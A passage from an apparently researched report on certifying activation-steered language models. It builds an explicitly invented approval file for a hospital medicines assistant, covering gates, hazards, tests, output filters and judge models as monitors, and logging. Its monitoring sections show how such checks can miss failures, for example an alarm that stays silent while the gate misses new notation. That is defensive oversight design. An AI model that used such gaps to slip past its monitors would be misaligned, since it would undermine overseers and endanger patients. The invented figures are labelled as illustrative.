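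Once every version had its own cut-off, only one of the three models clearly benefited from the pneumonia vectors. The better vector raised its score from 0.77 to 0.87, but the model still reported pneumonia in about 97 of the 234 healthy children. Without these controls, steering would have appeared to work in general. Regulators should ask for the same comparisons: a random vector, a vector for a trivial trait, and the unsteered model with its settings tuned.

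There is much less evidence in finance. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) steers how willing a model is to take gambles, which is quite different from approving loans or payments. There appear to be no published tests of steering on real lending or payment decisions.

### What formal guarantees cover

Statisticians can guarantee how often a gate opens, under one important assumption. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, sets out the method, called conformal risk control. A maker runs the gate on n past messages and counts k activations. It then picks a threshold for which:

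(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target rate

With 999 ordinary messages and a target of 2%, the maker can let the gate open on up to 19 of them, since (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 2%. The chance that the gate opens on the next ordinary message is then at most 2%, however the gate works. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses this method to limit how often a safety system intervenes, though that system changes the model's word choice instead of its activations.

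The guarantee assumes that the new message comes from the same mix as the old ones, which may not be true if a hospital starts serving different patients. It also holds only on average, so a gate could open on none of the English messages and 20% of the Spanish ones and still meet the 2% target if a tenth of patients wrote in Spanish. The guarantee does not cover what steering does to an answer once the gate opens.

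A maker could apply the same mathematics to the answers themselves, letting the system decline to answer when its confidence is low. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that this works well when the model is already good at the task. On a set of open-ended questions where the baseline risk was 80%, the method could certify nothing, even at a permitted risk of 20%.

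Other guarantees concern the steering mechanism. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) treats the model's layers as a system that changes step by step, and borrows robustness results from control engineering. These results may help engineers keep activations within a range, but nobody has shown which range corresponds to safe medical advice. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) offers a theory of how steering strength affects the next word, and describes the way strength is currently tuned as ad hoc and sometimes brittle.

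### The case for and against certification

Steering has practical advantages for a regulator. Hsu and colleagues' controller would add about 262,000 numbers to Llama-3.1-8B, roughly one for every 30,000 of the model's parameters. A maker can give the file that holds them a version number, compare it with the approved copy and log the steering strength α applied to each answer. If something goes wrong, setting α to zero restores the base model for the next answer, though it can't undo the effects of advice that a patient has already followed. Fine-tuning spreads its effects through the model, which makes them harder to log for each answer.

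The controller's vectors are also easier to interpret than LoRA's. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors detected the intended concept with 95% accuracy on average, compared with 72% for LoRA's learned directions. But Hsu and colleagues found that a learned controller using random directions succeeded 62% of the time, nearly as often as constant steering with the intended ones. A vector's label may therefore explain only part of what the controller does.

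The main objection to certifying steering is that its effects have no specification. Engineers can calculate how an aircraft's gain table will behave at any airspeed, but they can't calculate how doubling the steering strength will change a chatbot's advice. In *AxBench*, increasing the strength at earlier layers first made a concept more prominent and then less so. Inspectors can't tell from the numbers in a steering file whether the chatbot will send someone with chest pain to hospital.

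Drug regulators approve some medicines without fully understanding how they work, because trials show that they are effective. The maker of a steered chatbot could argue the same, and it would be a good argument if the trial covered the exact product and the patients who will use it. The argument is weaker for steering as a general technique, because a new base model or a second gate can change what a steering vector does, whereas a drug's molecule is the same for every patient.

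The evidence so far does not justify certifying a steering vector and gate separately from the model and the use the maker tested them for. A regulator could approve a particular steered product for a narrow purpose, but it would have to rely on tests of the whole product and on limits that work even when steering fails.

### Findings that would change this judgement

The most useful discovery would be a way to predict, before an answer reaches the user, whether steering will improve it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that, across several families of models, simple measures of how well the contrasting examples separate are related to how well steering works. These measures could help a maker reject a bad vector early, but they don't identify the inputs on which a good vector makes the answer worse. Liu also found no relationship between a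 detector's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question.

Independent teams could also strengthen the case by repeating a result on new data, with pass marks for the worst-affected inputs as well as the average. They would need human graders for at least a sample, because the automatic judge that Luo and colleagues tried matched human ratings too poorly to pass its validation check. Most of the favourable studies rely on judges of this kind.

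Results would be more convincing if they also held when the model changed. Hsu and colleagues tested four models with up to 70 billion parameters, and success on a translation task varied between them with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. If the same method of building vectors gave similar results in several successive versions of a large model, regulators could reasonably ask for less retesting after each update.

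Better base models could make some steering unnecessary. In a smaller test on ten patient records, Tripathi and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 resisted every false claim and all the pressure without steering. A hospital that can use such a model has little reason to accept the risks of steering a weaker one for this purpose, unless it must run a small model on its own computers to save money or protect privacy.

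## A worked approval file for a steered language model

A maker seeking approval for a steered language model today would have to submit one specific product for one narrow purpose. An invented example is a medicines-information assistant for hospital doctors, nurses and pharmacists. They type questions about drugs, and a language model from another company answers from a library of approved drug information. When the conversation suggests that the patient is pregnant or has kidney disease, a gate activates steering towards caution.

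No regulator has said what an approval file for a steered language model must contain. Existing rules specify some of the contents, and the maker would have to infer the rest.

| Part of the file | Existing rules | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The US and EU require design documents and controlled changes | Vectors, layers, strengths and thresholds each need a version number |
| Intended use | Both require a statement | It should name the conditions that open the gate |
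| Hazards | Both require a risk analysis | Missed and mistaken activation are separate hazards |
| Tests | Both require evidence of safety and performance | The maker should test with the gate forced open and forced shut |
| Logs | The EU AI Act will require automatic logs from August 2028 | Logs should include gate scores and steering strength |
| Fallback | No specific rule for this kind of product | The library page replaces the model's answer |
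| Monitoring | EU law requires surveillance after sale, and FDA requires reports of serious harm | The maker should track how often the gate opens |

The assistant's settings and test results below are also invented. Mirto and colleagues similarly built case studies from documented failure mechanisms and made-up defects, and they warn that their case studies are not empirical evidence.

### Intended use

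The maker would define the intended use narrowly. The assistant would answer hospital staff's questions about medicines for adult patients, with a reference for each statement and extra caution in pregnancy and kidney disease. It can't see patient records or place orders, and patients don't use it.

FDA might not regulate this product. US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's 2026 guidance interprets the four criteria for that exclusion, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. Arnold & Porter note that FDA considers whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The assistant's references help with that review because a nurse can check that a cited passage exists. Steering makes the review harder because the nurse can't see why the model recommended one drug over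 another. We assume below that FDA treats the assistant as a device.

In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions normally falls in class IIa or higher, so a notified body would have to assess the assistant. The maker applies the classification rules itself, and the notified body checks the result. The assistant could be in class III, the highest, because the wrong drug in pregnancy can cause irreversible harm. The AI Act would also apply, and Nannini and colleagues explain that it would regulate the base model and the assistant separately. The supplier has duties for the model, the maker has duties for the assistant, and the hospital has duties as the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices* says that this role belongs to the institution, not to the individual doctor or nurse.

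### Generative devices already authorized

The maker would look for similar products that regulators have already accepted. The best US candidate is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the submission (FDA, 2025). A clinician sets the treatment plan, the patient reports glucose readings and symptoms by voice or text, and the software works out the next dose from the plan.

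Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes a device in which a language model handles the conversation and a locked algorithm sets the dose. But FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* never mentions a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) inferred the design from the company's statements and patents, and cautioned that the company's June announcement might refer to a newer clearance. This uncertainty may explain why a government spokesperson still said in September that FDA had authorized no generative device.

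UpDoc's maker submitted usability studies and software documentation, but no clinical study. FDA also authorized a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The public summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five, including new default glucose targets, newly approved insulins, and support for languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. Every change must pass all its tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic. None of the listed changes involves a new language model or prompt.

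UpDoc is therefore a good precedent for putting dose calculations in ordinary software, but a poor one for steering. Even its language updates would be hard to copy. Under UpDoc's plan, a new language counts as a user interface improvement, but in the medicines assistant it would also change what the gate has to recognize, so the maker would have to retest the gate.

Europe has a closer match in Prof. Valmed, a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions from a database of medical sources. In April 2025, VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025) announced its certification in class IIb, for medium- to high-risk devices. VDE, a German technology organisation, helped develop the product. A second company, Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* reports, has since certified a tool for coding clinical records. (Tandem Health is not the insulin-pump maker.)

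Kirschner, Epping and colleagues asked Prof. Valmed 130 questions, four times each, in June 2025 (*Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, 2026). It answered 76.2% correctly, 14.6% inaccurately and 6.9% wrongly, and refused the rest, all of which concerned brain death. The rating of its answers varied between repeats on 17 questions. It did better than eight uncertified systems, none of which searched a restricted set of sources, but worse than one reasoning model that searched only two neurology websites.

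Prof. Valmed's certification shows that a notified body can accept a language model that writes free text for clinicians. The tests behind the certificate are not public, so the maker of the medicines assistant has no pass mark to copy from it. References may also be a weaker safeguard than they seem. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) found that Prof. Valmed often cited sources that seemed unrelated to the question, many of them drug information sheets. A nurse who is supposed to check each answer against its source can't do so if the source is about something else.

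There may be other precedents. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, FDA's public list does not yet identify devices that contain foundation models, but the agency plans to explore ways to tag them.

### The configuration under approval

The maker runs its own copy of an open-weight model because steering requires access to the model's activations, which the usual interfaces to hosted models don't provide. Running its own copy also prevents the supplier from suddenly replacing the model.

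| Item | Approved setting | Other settings tested |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Version 1, with 48 layers and 5,120 activations per token | None |
| Vectors | One for pregnancy and one for kidney disease | None |
| Layers steered | 20 to 24 | None |
| Steering strength | 6 when the gate is open, 0 when it is shut | 4, 5, 7 and 8 |
| Gate threshold | 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Prompt and drug library | Version 1 of each | None |
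| Filters and text-generation settings | Version 1 of each | None |

The maker stores a digital fingerprint of every file, and the assistant won't start if any file doesn't match its fingerprint. US rules already require makers to review, approve and document design changes, even those that need no submission. One can safely infer that a steering vector deserves the same control as program code, since a different vector can change every steered answer.

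The gate scores the whole conversation, because a nurse may mention a pregnancy once and ask about a drug ten messages later. It gives separate scores for pregnancy and kidney disease. If a patient is pregnant and has kidney disease, the software adds both vectors, and the maker has to test that combination on its own. Gurgurov and colleagues found that gates trained separately worked less well together.

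### Hazards

| Hazard | Example | Possible harm | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate misses a condition | A nurse writes "28/40", meaning 28 weeks pregnant, and asks about ibuprofen | Kidney problems in the unborn baby | The library's pregnancy warning appears beside the answer whether or not the gate opens |
| The gate opens by mistake | A patient with healthy kidneys once had a kidney stone, and the model suggests a low antibiotic dose | An infection gets worse | Ordinary software takes doses from the library |
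| The gate stays open | The nurse starts asking about another patient | Needless caution for the second patient | Each patient needs a new conversation |
| The gate opens correctly but steering spoils the answer | A pregnant woman has seizures, and the model hedges about magnesium sulfate, the standard treatment | Delay in an emergency | The library page for emergency drugs appears immediately |

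A product with only the steering component would have no protection against the first hazard. The fixed warning protects against part of that hazard and is far easier to verify. If fixed warnings turned out to prevent nearly all the harm, the maker should leave steering out, because every extra part needs tests and can fail.

### Tests with and without the component

Mirto and colleagues list five difficulties for ordinary software testing. Answers vary, failures arise between components, goals such as "escalate appropriately" are hard to specify exactly, working conditions vary, and behaviour can drift after release. The maker would therefore test whole conversations and run each one five times. It would count a conversation as a failure if any of the five answers is seriously wrong.

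The maker compares the approved assistant with four alternatives: no steering, a gate forced open, a random vector of the same strength, and a prompt instruction to be careful about pregnancy and kidney disease. If the instruction works as well as steering, the maker has little reason to seek approval for the steering component.

Suppose these are the results for pregnancy. The maker would need a similar set for kidney disease and another for patients with both.

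| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations where the gate misses the pregnancy | Upper 95% bound below 5% | 20 of 600, bound 4.8%: pass |
| Net reduction in failures from steering | 95% interval entirely above zero | 36 corrected and 6 spoiled, 2.9 to 7.1 points: pass |
| Previously correct conversations that steering spoils | At most 0.5% | 6 of 552, or 1.1%: fail |
| Ordinary conversations spoiled with the gate forced open | Upper 95% bound below 2% | 12 of 1,000, bound 1.9%: pass |

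The second and third marks come from Akhtyamov's test for software that edits its own instructions. The assistant fails in 48 of the 600 conversations (8%) without steering and in 18 (3%) with it. In a month with 200 conversations about pregnant patients, steering would prevent about twelve failures and cause about two.

Whether six spoiled test conversations are acceptable depends on which ones they are. If all six involve needless advice to consult a pharmacist, the maker could argue for a looser limit. If one involves magnesium sulfate, the maker should correct the fault and repeat the test on new conversations. The maker should decide which failures are acceptable before seeing the results, because afterwards it can find an excuse for almost any six.

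The pass marks also need a source, and Lenz would derive them from the product's design inputs, the needs and requirements the maker sets at the start. To measure current practice, the maker could ask nurses to answer the same questions using only the drug library. If the nurses made serious mistakes in 5% of cases, an assistant that failed in 3%, with an upper bound of 4.4%, would have a reasonable case. Meeting a pass mark of "better than the unsteered model" would show only that steering had improved a product that might still be unsuitable.

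### Output filters as monitors

Many language-model products have a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. Such a filter resembles runtime assurance, in which a verified monitor switches the system to a safe fallback, but only if engineers can define unsafe answers in terms that software can check.

Doses can meet this condition. For 40 listed drugs that the kidneys remove from the body, the assistant shows no dose until the user enters the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function. Ordinary software then copies the dose from a table. For enoxaparin, a drug against blood clots, the usual treatment dose is 1 mg per kilogram twice a day, but only once a day when clearance is below 30 mL a minute. An answer is unsafe if:

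displayed daily dose > limit(drug, clearance)

Engineers can verify this check the same way they verify other deterministic software. UpDoc has a comparable safeguard, according to the summary FDA published with the clearance letter. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The check works only on doses in a separate field. The model could still write "two tablets, morning and night" in its explanation, and a filter that looked for numbers followed by "mg" would miss it. The maker could stop the model from writing about these drugs' doses, but it would have to show that a second filter recognizes every way of expressing a dose, which is much harder than comparing two numbers.

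Insufficient caution can't be turned into a limit like this. An answer that recommends a drug and leaves out its danger in pregnancy may contain no false statement and no forbidden word. The maker could ask a second language model to judge whether each answer is cautious enough. If that judge caught 90% of dangerous answers in general, and its mistakes were independent of the assistant's, it would cut the failure rate from 3% to 0.3%. But if most of the remaining failures come from obscure notation such as "28/40", the judge may misread the same notation. If it caught only half of the failures, the rate would be 1.5%. Such a judge may be worth having, but nobody has verified it, so it can't serve as the monitor in a runtime-assurance argument.

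If the gate crashes or a filter blocks an answer, the assistant should show the library page and the hospital pharmacist's telephone number. It should not turn steering off and fall back to the base model, because in this product the unsteered model makes more dangerous mistakes about pregnant patients.

### Logs and monitoring

To replay an answer, the maker needs the configuration's version number, the full conversation, the library passages that the model received, the gate's scores, the steering strength, the random seed and the filters' decisions. Replays may still differ slightly, because graphics processors can round numbers differently when they handle several users' requests together. This can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Before release, the maker should replay 1,000 logged answers and report how many match the originals.

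After a dangerous answer, investigators can use the log to rerun the conversation with the steering strength set to zero. This test is impossible with most fine-tuned products. If the unsteered model gives the dangerous answer just as often, the fault probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in the prompt or the library.

The gate's activation rate is easy to monitor but can be misleading. Suppose staff hold 10,000 conversations a month and 200 concern pregnant patients. The gate opens on about 193 of those and mistakenly opens on 0.5% of the other 9,800, or 49. The maker therefore expects about 242 openings a month and sets an alarm for anything below 196 or above 288, which is three standard deviations from the expected count.

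| What happens | Openings per month | Missed pregnancies | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 242 | 7 | No |
| New staff use notation that the gate doesn't recognize | 209 | 40 | No |
| The hospital opens a maternity ward | 435 | 13 | Yes |

The alarm doesn't go off when the gate is missing a fifth of pregnancies, but it does when the gate is working as well as before. Rerunning the 600 test conversations wouldn't reveal the notation problem either, because the gate hasn't changed and would give them the same scores.

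The hospital could find the problem by matching conversations with patient records afterwards. Among the 200 conversations about pregnant patients, 40 misses instead of seven would be obvious. The maker doesn't have the records, so the contract would have to require the hospital to do the matching. The maker should also state in the file what happens at hospitals that can't do it.

### Five changes after approval

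The table gives the likely result of five changes the maker might later want to make. "Existing" marks current law, guidance or adopted rules, and "inference" marks a judgement about how they would apply. The EU column describes the AI Act's high-risk rules, which do not apply yet.

| Change | FDA practice | EU AI Act | By analogy with aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate threshold moves from 0.60 to 0.55, within the tested range | Existing: no submission if an authorized PCCP lists the change and it passes the plan's tests | Existing: not a substantial modification if the first assessment foresaw it | Inference: a routine, approved change to a verified data file |
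| New vector for pregnancy | Inference: a PCCP could list a rebuild by the same method; otherwise probably a new submission | Inference: acceptable if the maker planned the method and tests; otherwise probably substantial | Inference: not acceptable, because engineers can't verify all the behaviour that results from the numbers |
| Third condition, liver disease | Inference: a new submission, unless the PCCP names liver disease and its tests | Inference: probably substantial, unless the first assessment covered it | Inference: a new function with its own requirements and safety assessment |
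| Version 2 of the base model | Inference: a new submission | Inference: substantial | Inference: new software, which needs verification from the beginning |
| Automatic tuning of strength from user feedback | Existing: FDA will consider plans for automatic updates. Inference: this one would probably fail | Existing: exempt if planned and assessed in advance. Inference: hard to assess | Existing: EASA's guidance excludes models that adapt in operation |

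A US maker needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and no PCCP covers it. In the EU, the maker must separately check whether device law requires the notified body to approve the change.

The threshold is the easiest change because the maker already has the evidence. It has graded every test conversation with the gate forced open and forced shut. For a single reply, the number of failures at any threshold t is:

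steered failures with scores of t or more + unsteered failures with scores below t

The maker can therefore calculate the result at 0.55 without running the model again. The maker would still have to rerun long conversations, because a cautious first answer may change what the nurse asks next.

A PCCP suits that change because the maker can list it exactly. The maker could also name liver disease in the plan, but this is harder because going from two conditions to three raises the number of possible combinations from three to seven, so the plan would need tests for four more. A plan to add "other relevant conditions" would not list any specific change that FDA could assess.

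The new base model shows the limits of a PCCP most clearly, because the maker can't specify tests for the weaknesses of a model that nobody has built. The maker's old steering vectors also may not work on it. If version 2 has 6,144 activations per token, the software can't add a vector of 5,120 numbers and will report an error. A successor with the same number of activations is more dangerous, because the software will run normally even though the old vector's direction may no longer represent caution. The vector could then amount to a random disturbance, since two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014 in magnitude, where 1 means identical. If the supplier built the successor by training version 1 further, the direction may be preserved, but the maker can find out only by testing.

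The maker should also test version 2 without steering, since a better model may not need it. Refusing all updates has a drawback too, because it keeps the product on an older model. Kirschner and colleagues warn that certification may slow the adoption of newer models, and note that Prof. Valmed reportedly still had a GPT-4-based design. FDA hasn't decided how to treat supplier updates. Arnold & Porter report that the options in its discussion paper range from recording the update in the maker's own quality system to obtaining authorization beforehand.

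Automatic tuning would change only one number, the assistant's steering strength, between 4 and 8, but the feedback guiding it would be skewed against caution. A nurse can see when an answer is needlessly cautious and will mark it down, but will rarely learn that an answer was not cautious enough, since the harm may appear months later. The steering strength would therefore probably drift down to 4 and stay there. Feedback from Akhtyamov's simulated analysts had the same gap, and in just over half the runs without a full admission test, the software ended up missing more than a tenth of the cases it should have flagged.

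The maker could allow only the five tested strengths, because the effects of strengths between them are unknown. It should then expect the lowest to become the normal setting and require it to meet the full pass marks. If strength 4 passes, a person could choose it without any need for tuning, but if it fails, the software must not be able to select it.

### The same component in a bank

A US bank could put the same kind of gate in an assistant for its loan officers, to steer the model towards caution when a conversation suggests that a borrower is in financial difficulty. The Federal Reserve's model-risk guidance, SR 26-2, would not apply because it excludes generative AI, so the bank would have no supervisory standard for the file and would not need anyone's approval before using the assistant. The configuration list, hazard table and tests would still be useful to the bank, and to examiners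 who asked how it controls the system. Other laws would still apply. US lending rules, for example, forbid lenders from assuming that some groups of applicants are more likely to have children and lose income as a result. A gate that responded to signs of pregnancy, which is a safety feature in the hospital, could therefore lead a bank to break the law. The bank would have to test whether its gate opened more often for some groups of borrowers than for others in the same financial position, which the hospital's file doesn't do.
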